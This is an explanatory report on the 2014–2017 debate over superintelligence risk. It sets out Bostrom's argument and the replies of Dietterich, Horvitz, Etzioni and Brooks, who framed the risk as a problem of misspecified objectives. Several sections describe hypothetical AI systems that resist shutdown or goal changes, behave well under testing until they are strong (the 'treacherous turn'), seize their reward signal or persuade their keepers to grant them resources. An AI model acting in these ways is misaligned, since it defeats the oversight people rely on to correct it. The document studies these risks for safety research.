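# How Mainstream AI Researchers Recast Superintelligence Fears as a Software-Specification Problem, 2014 to 2017

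## What fears about superintelligence were AI researchers answering in 2014?

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as a machine intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills (*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2003). Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, falls well short of this definition because it could only play chess. No machine in 2014 met it either.

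In 2014, the idea that people might build a superintelligent machine and lose control of it spread from a few philosophers and technologists to the newspapers. Several senior AI researchers replied, and four of them, Oren Etzioni, Thomas Dietterich, Eric Horvitz and Rodney Brooks, treated much of the alarm as a concern about software problems: programming errors, instructions that leave out what people meant, badly designed measures of success, and machines without common sense. This report uses "the specification reading" for the view that fears about superintelligence are fears of wrongly instructed or wrongly designed software. The four held this view in different forms and to different degrees.

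### The warnings of 2014

The year's first prominent warning was an opinion piece prompted by the thriller *Transcendence*, which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and colleagues (2014) published on 1 May in The Independent, a British newspaper. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Hawking and the other two signatories, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, were physicists. They argued that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They imagined such a machine out-manipulating human leaders and inventing weapons nobody understands, but did not explain what would lead it to act against people's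 interests.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* explained the fear. It came out in Britain on 3 July (EA Forum, *Superintelligence*) and in the United States on 1 September. On 3 August, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, 2014). The book, a dense work of philosophy, then became a *New York Times* best-seller, which the New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described as curious.

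Musk went further on 24 October, when he answered an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). His best-remembered line is in the headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. On 2 December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

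By the end of 2014, newspaper readers had seen AI compared to demons and nuclear weapons, and had read warnings that humans would lose an evolutionary race against it. Bostrom's book makes a different argument, and much of the quarrel that followed depended on whether a researcher was answering the newspaper warnings or the book.

The press also presented the dispute as one between famous outsiders and the people who build AI. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, collected examples of this coverage and countered with a list of prominent AI scientists who shared the worry. They included Russell, Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the main textbook on learning from rewards, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Because the list was hand-picked, it cannot show how common the worry was among AI researchers, which would take a survey.

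### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2012) worked out the argument's two central claims in *The Superintelligent Will*, before the book appeared. In a September 2014 interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explained all five steps of the argument in plain words.

1. People may one day build a machine that outperforms them at nearly everything, including the design of better machines. Bostrom put no year on this ("Nobody knows"), but he thought the last stretch, from roughly human ability to far beyond it, might take days.
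2. Intelligence does not settle what a machine aims at. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. His name for this is the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach.
3. Very different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful. Whatever a machine is for, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal unaltered, gets smarter, gets better technology and gets more resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
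4. Harm to people follows as a side effect. People might interfere, and they also occupy land and consist of matter that could serve the goal. "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources," runs a footnote to the 2012 paper.
5. Correction is difficult. The same reasoning that makes a machine keep running gives it grounds to prevent anyone from switching it off or rewriting its goal.

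Bostrom uses a story to explain why testing a machine before releasing it may not be enough. Manchester University's *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reproduces the passage from the book. Driverless trucks crash now and then, engineers make them smarter, and the crashes become rarer, so people conclude that smarter means safer. A research team then builds a general machine intelligence, watches it behave well in a closed test environment, and releases it. But a weak system with bad aims has every reason to cooperate until it is strong, so good behavior in the test is little evidence of good behavior afterwards. Bostrom calls this change in behavior the treacherous turn.

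A machine could become dangerous without plotting to. Suppose its final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the best method it has is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. The goal is unchanged, but the machine has found a better way to achieve it as worded.

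Each step had its doubters. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book favorably in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) but also collected objections to the idea of a sudden leap. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills, with no single point where it can be improved, so one project was unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, suspected that rising complexity might limit both machines and brains.

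Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and he denied that giving a machine any chosen goal would be easy in practice. He argued that the drive to acquire resources without limit applies most clearly to a machine that has no serious rivals and can expand easily. Among competitors of similar power, he wrote, the reasoning gets complicated in ways nobody yet fully understood.

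### The paperclip example

The most famous illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach into them. Bostrom used it in the 2003 paper, where the machine converts the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. In the 2014 interview he added that the machine might eliminate people so that they could not switch it off, because switching it off would mean fewer paperclips, and that it might also use the atoms in their bodies.

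Bostrom chose paperclips because nobody could think them wicked. The machine in his example is dangerous without bearing malice toward anyone. Its goal would be harmless in a weak machine and becomes lethal only when the machine is enormously capable and values nothing else. Limiting the goal does not obviously help. Bostrom imagined a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. Afterward, it could still use spare resources to keep checking the count, because each check makes success slightly more certain and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to stop.

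The 2003 paper attributes such a goal to well-meaning programmers who "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". The 2012 paper allows that designers might engineer the goal, but also that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit that brain's motives. It adds that even someone who knows almost nothing about the final goal can predict the useful intermediate aims. The argument therefore does not need a programmer typing in a goal, though the popular story nearly always had one.

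Some readers of Bostrom's book described the danger as a programming mistake, so software engineers who understood it that way had not invented the idea. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, told the story of the paperclip machine and summed it up as "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race." In Chen's account of Bostrom's view, the danger came from a powerful nonhuman agent without common sense. John Danaher, an academic lawyer who blogged about the book chapter by chapter, wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that even a minor error by programmers in specifying the goal system could end in a spectacular failure.

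### Objectives, bugs and wrong specifications

The researchers who replied spoke of objective functions, bugs and specifications, and these terms have fairly exact meanings.

An objective function is the quantity that a system is built or trained to make as large or as small as possible. Depending on the field, it is also called a utility function, reward function or evaluation function. *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) mentions route planning by satellite navigation among the everyday uses of AI. A route planner compares possible routes and picks the one with the lowest score. If the score is travel time, then travel time is the planner's objective function, and scenery, tolls and the driver's stress will not affect its choice unless someone includes them in the score.

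An engineer can write a system's objective function by hand, for example by scoring a route on its total minutes plus five for every toll. Training can also shape the function. The engineer collects thousands of trips that real drivers chose, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its scores favor the routes those drivers took. Nobody then decides how many minutes a toll is worth. The trained program has an implicit value that fits the examples but may be a poor guide in a city the examples didn't cover. People still choose the data and the measure of fit, but the resulting function is harder to read and check than one written by hand.

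A program can fail because of a bug or because its specification, the statement of what it should do, is wrong. Suppose a route planner's specification calls for the fastest route. If a slip in the code makes the planner add up the minutes wrongly and return a slower route, that is a bug. If the specification is wrong, the planner can fail even though its code is faultless. It finds the fastest route but sends heavy trucks past a primary school at eight in the morning, because the specification doesn't mention schools. Testing the program against its specification will catch the bug but never the omission, because a program that ignores schools still meets its specification.

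The paperclip machine, in these terms, has a wrong specification and may have no bugs. Bugs tend to make a system worse at its task, so better engineering normally removes them. But a better engine behind a wrong specification pursues the wrong thing more effectively. The broader term for this is the specification problem, meaning the gap between what people want from a system and what they have told it, written into it or rewarded it for. In practice the two failures can be hard to separate. A programmer who means to penalize long trips but types a minus where a plus belongs has introduced a bug, and the resulting planner skillfully seeks out long trips.

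### The four who replied

Rodney Brooks had directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory for a decade and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner; in 2014 he was running a newer firm, Rethink Robotics, according to MIT CSAIL's *Former CSAIL director's fear* (2014). In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, dated 11 November 2014, his advice about malevolent AI was "relax. Chill."

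In 2014 Oren Etzioni, a professor at the University of Washington since 1991, was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up the institute that year, partly to counter alarm about AI, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), published on 9 December, included extracts from Etzioni's answer to Musk and Hawking.

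Thomas Dietterich was a distinguished professor at Oregon State University. Linn noted in *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here's what researchers are doing* that Dietterich was also president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, when he and Horvitz published their joint article in October 2015.

Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond, Washington, had taken up the subject well before it made headlines. As president of the AAAI in 2008 and 2009, he commissioned a study of long-term AI futures. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) described that study as the origin of a much longer project.

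### What the proponents said they feared

While Brooks and Etzioni were writing, people worried about advanced AI were already complaining that critics were attacking the wrong claims. Luke Muehlhauser directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit devoted to the risks of advanced AI. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in December 2014, he tried to correct two misunderstandings.

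One fear was that research would start too late. Muehlhauser said that he and Bostrom both expected human-level machines later than AI scientists typically did, but they wanted research to start early because they thought the work would take several decades, as with climate change. Many of the replies pointed out how limited the AI of 2014 was, which did little to weaken their case.

The other fear concerned the machine's goals. It would use every available resource to pursue them, and people would die as a side effect. Muehlhauser thought a machine was unlikely to "wake up" and want to kill people, or to be malicious, because both ideas project human psychology onto software. Besides making paperclips, his examples included goals that somebody might really give a machine, such as winning an election or detecting terrorists. He cited Russell's points that human values are very hard to pin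 down, so a machine's goals may not match them, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to gather resources in order to succeed at its task. He also quoted his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else."

Reassurance about malevolent robots does not address this version of the fear. An answer about badly given instructions comes much closer, because it accepts that the problem is the gap between a stated goal and what people care about. The remaining dispute is whether ordinary engineering can close that gap, and whether anyone would get a second attempt if the first failed. Muehlhauser wrote that his points alone do not establish a serious threat to humanity, and that a few more decades of research might make the technical problems look less daunting, much as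 the world dealt with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

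## How did Dietterich and Horvitz turn the fear into a problem of bugs and badly given instructions?

Dietterich and Horvitz accepted that a machine could do great harm by following an instruction literally, and they argued that many stories about runaway superintelligence describe this kind of failure. They first published the argument on 26 January 2015 in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post on a computing research blog. A fuller version appeared that October as a Viewpoint, a three-page opinion article, in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery.

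### Five classes of risk

Most of the Viewpoint concerns the near future. Society was beginning to let software make decisions that could endanger lives or fortunes, and Dietterich and Horvitz wanted computer scientists to work hard on five kinds of risk: bugs, cyberattacks, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared autonomy and socioeconomic effects.

Dietterich and Horvitz used "bugs" to mean programming errors in AI software. Ordinary software has them too, and some have caused deaths, but engineers test the programs that fly airliners and spacecraft to a very high standard. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted AI to meet that standard and saw two obstacles. It is hard to guarantee the behavior of a system that learned its rules from data, and any system working in the open world will meet situations its designers did not foresee. They recommended verification, which means checking, by mathematical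 proof where possible, that a program meets its specification. They also recommended self-monitoring, in which a second process compares the system's behavior with the designer's core intentions and steps in or raises an alarm when the two diverge. The monitor needs its own statement of those intentions, so it would also miss anything that statement left out.

AI systems are vulnerable to cyberattacks like any other software, but they also give attackers new targets. An intruder could redirect a system without breaking its code by tampering with the data it learns from or with the preferences and trade-offs in its objective function. Dietterich and Horvitz called for more security research, machine learning to recognize malicious software, and self-monitoring to detect abnormal internal behavior. They did not want AI systems to control high-stakes decisions until those systems could survive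 large-scale attacks.

Dietterich and Horvitz used the name "Sorcerer's Apprentice" for systems that carry out a command literally, with harmful results. The name comes from the tale of an apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water, cannot stop it, and floods the house. As a remedy, the two researchers proposed systems that work out what people intend, ask for directions when unsure, and stay open to feedback.

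Shared autonomy covers tasks in which control passes between a person and a machine. A pilot who has not been watching closely does not clearly understand the situation when the autopilot hands over control. The Viewpoint has a footnote on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985 after an engine lost power and the captain took over from the autopilot. The crew regained control and landed. Dietterich and Horvitz thought AI could help by predicting when a person will have to take control and supplying the necessary information in time.

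The socioeconomic risks are lost jobs and a more unequal distribution of wealth. Dietterich and Horvitz thought automation was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and the median wage. They offered no technical remedy and left the problem to economic policy.

Dietterich and Horvitz classed superintelligence with the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem rather than with bugs. They wrote that the troubling scenarios are cases where humans "have failed to correctly instruct the AI system". A machine with flawless code could fail in this way, so their view was more careful than the slogan that superintelligence is just a software bug. They added that a system need not be intelligent to cause disaster. An autonomous system with access to weapons, financial markets or equipment for synthesizing biologically active molecules could be especially dangerous without human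 oversight.

### The car and the airport

As an example of a badly given instruction, Dietterich and Horvitz imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" They asked whether the car would drive at 125 mph, putting pedestrians and other drivers at risk. Simple arithmetic, which they did not include, shows how a car with no fault in its code could make that choice.

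Suppose the airport is 20 miles away. The trip takes 9.6 minutes at 125 mph and 20 minutes at 60 mph. If the car's objective function is travel time alone, 125 mph wins by 10.4 minutes, and the car has done exactly what the passenger asked. An engineer can change the result by adding the expected harm:

cost = minutes of travel + (chance of a serious crash × price of a crash, in minutes)

In a hypothetical example, the chance of a serious crash is 1 in 100 at the higher speed and 1 in 100,000 at the lower one.

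| | 125 mph | 60 mph | Car chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost when only time counts | 9.6 | 20.0 | 125 mph |
| Cost when a crash is priced at 500 minutes | 14.6 | 20.0 | 125 mph |
| Cost when a crash is priced at 10,000 minutes | 109.6 | 20.1 | 60 mph |

The car's choice changes when the penalty for a crash exceeds roughly 1,041 minutes, a little over 17 hours. Someone therefore has to set that penalty, and one that looks reasonable can still lead the car to drive at 125 mph.

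Setting the right penalty for crashes doesn't correct other omissions from the car's objective. A second route might run 18 miles along the hard shoulder, which ambulances need. At 60 mph it takes 18 minutes and, with the same chance of a crash, has a total penalty of 18.1. The car takes the shoulder because its objective has no penalty for blocking an ambulance. The engineer can add one, but the objective will still omit something else.

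Dietterich and Horvitz wanted the system to consider what the speaker means and whether most people would judge the resulting behavior "normal" or "reasonable". A passenger who tells a self-driving car to hurry usually means as fast as the law and safety allow, but one who is bleeding badly may mean something else by the same words, so the car should ask. Dietterich and Horvitz also wanted the system to stay open to feedback, which addresses the other half of the sorcerer's apprentice problem, that he couldn't stop the broom.

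These requirements describe a good system but don't explain how to build one. People worried about the risk also repeatedly objected that a machine could work out what a passenger wants and still not act on it. The example was easy to teach, though. Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, listed the "Sorcerer's Apprentice Scenario" among the important concerns about AI in his course slides (Weld, in *Beneficial AI*).

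### From the January post to the October article

In the January post, the car drove at 300 mph and ran over pedestrians. No road car on sale in 2015 could go that fast, but many could reach 125 mph, the speed in the revised example.

The passage on superintelligence changed more. In January, Dietterich and Horvitz moved directly from the speeding car to fears of out-of-control superintelligences that threaten humanity's survival, and attributed all of these cases to people failing to instruct the algorithm correctly. In October they wrote that "many of" the dystopian scenarios are "variations on this theme". The new wording allows for scenarios with other causes, although they did not name any.

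They also dropped the January post's sentence placing doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". Dietterich used nearly the same phrase in March in an interview with his university, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015). There he applied it to machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate people, a story that Bostrom and Muehlhauser did not believe either. He told Stauth that the biggest risk was that complex algorithms "may not always work", and that people should design systems that stay safe when their AI components make mistakes.

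In the October article, Dietterich and Horvitz instead wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating the loss of control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even if they judge the risk to be "very small and far in the future". They wanted deeper study of whether superintelligence, or anything else, could lead to even a temporary loss of control. If researchers found a significant risk, the field would have to develop and adopt practices to reduce it. In Microsoft's own account of the article, Linn quoted the "any pathway" sentence first.

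By then the press had already reported Horvitz's view. When Prowse (2015) tweeted a link to a BBC story on 28 January, two days after the blog post, the headline was "AI will not kill us, says Microsoft Research chief". The BBC News story now has a slightly more cautious title, *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. Its quotations come from a video that marked Horvitz's receipt of the AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize. Asked about losing control of some kinds of intelligence, he had replied, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." His reason was that people would be very proactive in how they put AI systems to use, so his confidence depended on people doing safety work. The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI 'will not end human race'* reported that he had "dismissed fears".

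Earlier that month, the press had distorted the story in the opposite direction. Dietterich and Horvitz had both signed an open letter on AI safety, and the headlines about it were so alarming that Popular Science published a rebuttal, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Within three weeks, the press had portrayed the two men as part of a panic and then as dismissing it.

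The blog post also annoyed people on LessWrong, a web forum where many of those worried about superintelligence wrote. A contributor posted an extract and presented it as an attempt to play down the risk. Another reader, who knew something of both men's views, doubted this and read the original. The reader complained that the extract stopped mid-paragraph, just before Dietterich and Horvitz turned to the work still to do. The contributor replied that the two men really had written the line about science fiction, but offered to add the missing paragraphs and change the thread's title, which is now *(misleading title removed)*.

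The title was unfair, but the contributor's arguments deserve an answer. One was that the proposed remedies were far beyond the technology of 2015. AI systems were notoriously bad at noticing when they had lost track of what was going on, and no one knew how to give them a sense of what is reasonable. The contributor also pointed out that a problem does not go away because it is old. This criticism was sound, and Dietterich's own experiments later supported it.

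The contributor also complained that Dietterich and Horvitz never considered whether superintelligence makes control qualitatively harder. The same complaint applies to the October text. They required that AI systems always be open for feedback, but this does not answer Bostrom's point about machines that resist correction unless somebody can show how to make a machine keep accepting correction. Their part in the open letter shows that they knew of work on this question.

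### The panel, the hundred-year study and the open letter

Horvitz had already raised the question of control with AI researchers through the panel he set up as AAAI president. It met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Dietterich and Etzioni but not Brooks.

The panel divided into three groups, which covered long-term outcomes and control, shorter-term challenges, and ethics and law. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, published an interim account that August (Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). It records "overall skepticism" about a large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The group on control suggested telling the public how unlikely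 such outcomes were. The panelists still agreed that more research on ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could estimate its likelihood through technical work.

The chairs chose Asilomar partly for its symbolism, because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman noted that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers described their own field's progress as somewhat disappointing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel met, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception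 was finally starting to work. The panel's skepticism is therefore good evidence of what leading researchers thought in 2009, but the field then moved faster than they expected.

Horvitz wanted something that would last longer than a single panel. Early in 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, he proposed to Stanford University a program that would assess AI's effects on people and society every five years for a century. Stanford accepted in June. Horvitz's list of possible topics for this One Hundred Year Study included privacy, democracy, war, criminal uses and the loss of control of AI systems. On loss of control, he asked whether the feared outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would make them less likely. He was also already considering the remedy for the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, asking whether a system could recognize that it did not know enough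 to act and turn to people for help understanding a situation or a goal.

He did not think loss of control was the most likely source of harm. In the same document he predicted that delays in putting useful AI to work, for example in hospitals, would probably continue to outweigh the worries some people had voiced. But he also wrote that anxieties about control need addressing "even if they are unwarranted". In 2014 he thought an inquiry might either calm people by showing that a bad outcome is infeasible or find ways to make one less likely.

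The open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped to run. On 11 January 2015, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed (CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015)), and the total later passed 8,000. The institute's list of prominent signatories begins with Russell, Dietterich and Horvitz, and does not include Brooks. Etzioni, Musk, Hawking and Bostrom also signed.

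People who disagreed about superintelligence could all sign the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, because they only had to agree that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and that research toward this was timely. They did not have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, so their signatures show support for the research but very little about how dangerous each of them thought superintelligence was.

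In an attached paper, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark explained what the research would involve. They thanked Dietterich and Horvitz, among many others, for their feedback. They divided the near-term technical work into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means checking whether the engineer built the system right, while validity means checking whether it was the right system to build. Security means protecting the system from intruders, and control means ensuring that people can still correct it after it starts running.

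The division between verification and validity is a precise version of the distinction between bugs and wrong specifications. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behavior satisfies ψ", where φ is the designer's assumptions about the world and ψ is the formal requirements. Even a system with a perfect proof can do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is wrong. The airport car might skid on ice because φ assumed dry roads, or hit a pedestrian because ψ required only arrival in the shortest time.

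Russell and colleagues used a robot vacuum cleaner to illustrate a wrong ψ. If its task is to clean up as much dirt as possible and it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. They observed that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, and that nobody can verify the specification, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

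The long-term part of the paper covers problems that the Viewpoint omits. Spelling out human preferences in full may be impractical for a system that acts across many domains, and a very capable system that learns from rewards might seize control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. Russell and colleagues also discussed Bostrom's point that a capable system would avoid being switched off or repurposed. They called systems without that tendency "corrigible" and thought research on them looked tractable. Dietterich and Horvitz had therefore commented on a paper that set out the harder form of the problem nine months before the Viewpoint appeared.

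### Dietterich's work on robustness

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, partly for an open grants competition. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, records that $200,000 was recommended for Dietterich's project on detecting and explaining anomalies. Musk thus helped to fund a researcher who thought his alarm was overdone. The grant supported the work behind Dietterich's presidential address to the AAAI, published in fall 2017 as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017).

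In the address he asked how an AI system can stay safe when it does not know enough about the world. He listed five things it must withstand: mistakes by its human operators, misspecified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model of the world, and aspects of the world missing from the model. He called a misspecified goal "a particularly serious form of human error" and again used the example of the car and the airport. He then set misspecified goals aside, along with operator mistakes and cyberattacks, to concentrate on errors and omissions in the system's model.

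One passage nonetheless comes close to the worry about objective functions. Computer scientists like to state a problem as an objective and then find the best solution. This approach "assumes that the optimization objective is correct", Dietterich wrote, and so it is not robust. The calculated best solution often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow, where the model is most likely to be wrong. The airport car reaches such an edge when it drives as fast as its engine permits.

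He went on to describe eight ideas for making AI more robust. One was to make planners more cautious. A planner normally chooses the course of action with the highest average return, but a cautious planner maximizes the average of the worst tenth of possible outcomes. In Dietterich's illustration, this raised the average of the worst tenth from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up some of the best outcomes. The cautious plan also protects against errors in the planner's model. Other researchers had proved that it is the best defense against an imaginary adversary who can make any whole course of events up to ten times likelier than the planner believes.

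The adversary may change the probabilities but not the rewards. A car that planned this way would guard against its own errors about traffic but would still ignore pedestrians if nobody had put them in the objective. None of the eight ideas starts from the possibility that the goal is wrong, although Dietterich also recommended giving systems a broader understanding of the world, which might reduce literal-minded mistakes.

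His experiments bear more directly on the advice to "ask for directions", which a system can follow only if it recognizes when it faces something unfamiliar. Dietterich's group had trained a program to sort pictures of stream insects into 54 groups, and it did well on those groups. But real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the program assigned all of them to one of the 54 groups. When the researchers let it decline to answer if its confidence was low, it still accepted 20 percent of the unfamiliar objects and rejected 20 percent of the familiar ones.

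A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs did better in a test with letters of the alphabet. The researchers showed it examples of A and B, then measured whether it could spot the letters C to Z as new. To miss fewer than 5 percent of the new letters, it had to reject half of the A's and B's. A car with a detector like that would stop for directions on half of its ordinary trips. Dietterich reported these results as a measure of how much work remained, and in 2017 the remedy he and Horvitz had proposed was still a research goal. Dietterich's later lecture slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, list "errors in the problem formulation" first among the failures that a robust system must survive.

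### Dietterich on the intelligence explosion

The instruction argument explains why a powerful machine might do harm, but not how a machine would become powerful. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in the Viewpoint that a runaway chain of self-improvement conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits of algorithms, although self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability. They acknowledged that nobody had studied the possibility formally in any depth.

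Dietterich explained the reasoning in an essay for Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and writers. In Dietterich (2015), *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, he objected to the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, as if researchers were piling up a substance he called "Smartonium" that would go off once there was enough of it. An explosion would require a system that repeats four steps:

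1. It runs experiments on the world, since pure reasoning rarely produces new scientific knowledge outside mathematics and parts of physics.
2. It discovers simplifying structures that make hard problems easier to solve.
3. It uses those discoveries to design new computers and algorithms.
4. It gives the new systems autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the process.

Finding simplifying structures matters because, as far as anyone knows, the work needed to solve most interesting problems grows exponentially with their size. Suppose that adding one element to a problem doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can then handle a problem only about ten elements larger, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. Faster hardware alone therefore helps very little, and a self-improving machine would have to keep finding such structures. But Dietterich wrote that few engineers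 or computer scientists would say their own research had reached its limits, and that with enough repetition "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

Dietterich located the danger in the fourth step, and knew of no system that had carried it out. He proposed preventing an explosion by limiting the resources that an automated designer can give to the things it designs. Some people had argued that a devious machine could persuade its keepers to give it more, which Dietterich thought made great science fiction. He thought limiting resources was easy in practice because engineers do it whenever they test a new device.

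Dietterich's comparison with ordinary testing is the weak point in his answer. Engineers limit a new device until they trust it, but the machine in Bostrom's treacherous turn earns trust by behaving well while it is weak. Dietterich's answer requires people to keep the limits in place after a long run of good results, when removing them would be profitable. His own rule was stricter than ordinary testing. He wrote that people must understand such systems before devoting large resources to them, and must not "grant autonomy to systems that we do not understand".

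## Why did Etzioni think intelligent machines would not pursue goals of their own?

Dietterich and Horvitz worried about machines that follow instructions too literally. Etzioni's first reply to Musk and Hawking addressed the fear that a machine would stop taking instructions and pursue goals of its own. He thought people feared this because they had confused intelligence with autonomy, which go together in humans. He used "autonomy" to mean a system's freedom to choose its own goals and actions, as distinct from its skill at a task.

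### Intelligence and autonomy

In December 2014, Etzioni wrote in the online magazine Backchannel that the popular dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", assuming that a smart computer will create its own goals and have a will of its own. In the extracts that the University of Washington published, he compared this to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. A calculator already multiplies better than any person, but it does so only when asked, and making it a million times faster would not change that.

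Etzioni blamed the confusion on people's fear of becoming irrelevant. He also made a separate argument about timing, that the software of 2014 could not read elementary school textbooks or pass a fourth-grade science test. Unlike his argument about autonomy, this one would no longer hold once machines could do these things. In 2016 he told Scientific American that AI could "absolutely" spell doom for humanity over a thousand years or more, though he placed such risks decades or centuries away. He also surveyed AI researchers that year about the same question of timing.

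Etzioni (2017) made the argument about autonomy most fully in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a public lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey on 4 October 2017. He began by explaining that in machine learning, people choose the categories, such as cats and dogs, and label the examples by hand. An algorithm then builds a statistical model that sorts new examples into those categories. He called the algorithm's part "the last mile of learning", because people had already decided what the system was for.

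His main example was AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Etzioni imagined meeting it at a party. It could not play poker, cross the street or explain its moves, and it did not know that it had won. It chose moves within a game of Go but could not decide to play something else. He used a two-by-two table to show that a system can have a great deal of intelligence and almost no autonomy, or the reverse. The version below contains his examples, including the calculator from the 2014 article.

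| | Low intelligence | High intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **High autonomy** | Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night; computer viruses | Etzioni's seven-year-old son |
| **Low autonomy** | A calculator | AlphaGo |

Etzioni said that computer viruses are stupid but dangerous because they copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help. Similarly, he argued that a weapon that can fly halfway around the world and kill someone with no human in the loop is frightening because of its autonomy, and that more intelligence might help it avoid killing civilians.

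Etzioni called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal", the word Bostrom had used for intelligence and final goals. The two claims are compatible, because Etzioni claimed only that an intelligent machine need not have a goal of its own. Neither man thought that a machine would develop human ambitions simply by becoming intelligent.

Etzioni developed this last point with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Released prisoners and unsupervised teenagers may do wrong because they finally act on desires that others had held in check. The Etzionis argued that machines have no such desires, however smart they become. They found it hard to see why driverless cars would unite to march on Washington.

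### Why a given goal is enough

A machine can do harm by pursuing a goal that people give it, without inventing one of its own. LessWrong readers raised this objection within days of the 2014 article, in comments on *Etzioni*, a link post by SeekingEternity (2014). One wrote that a general problem solver carelessly instructed to make the trains run on time might try to exterminate humanity to do it. Another pointed out that an autonomous AI doesn't have to create its own final goals, since the will that people give it is "perfectly adequate" to cause disaster.

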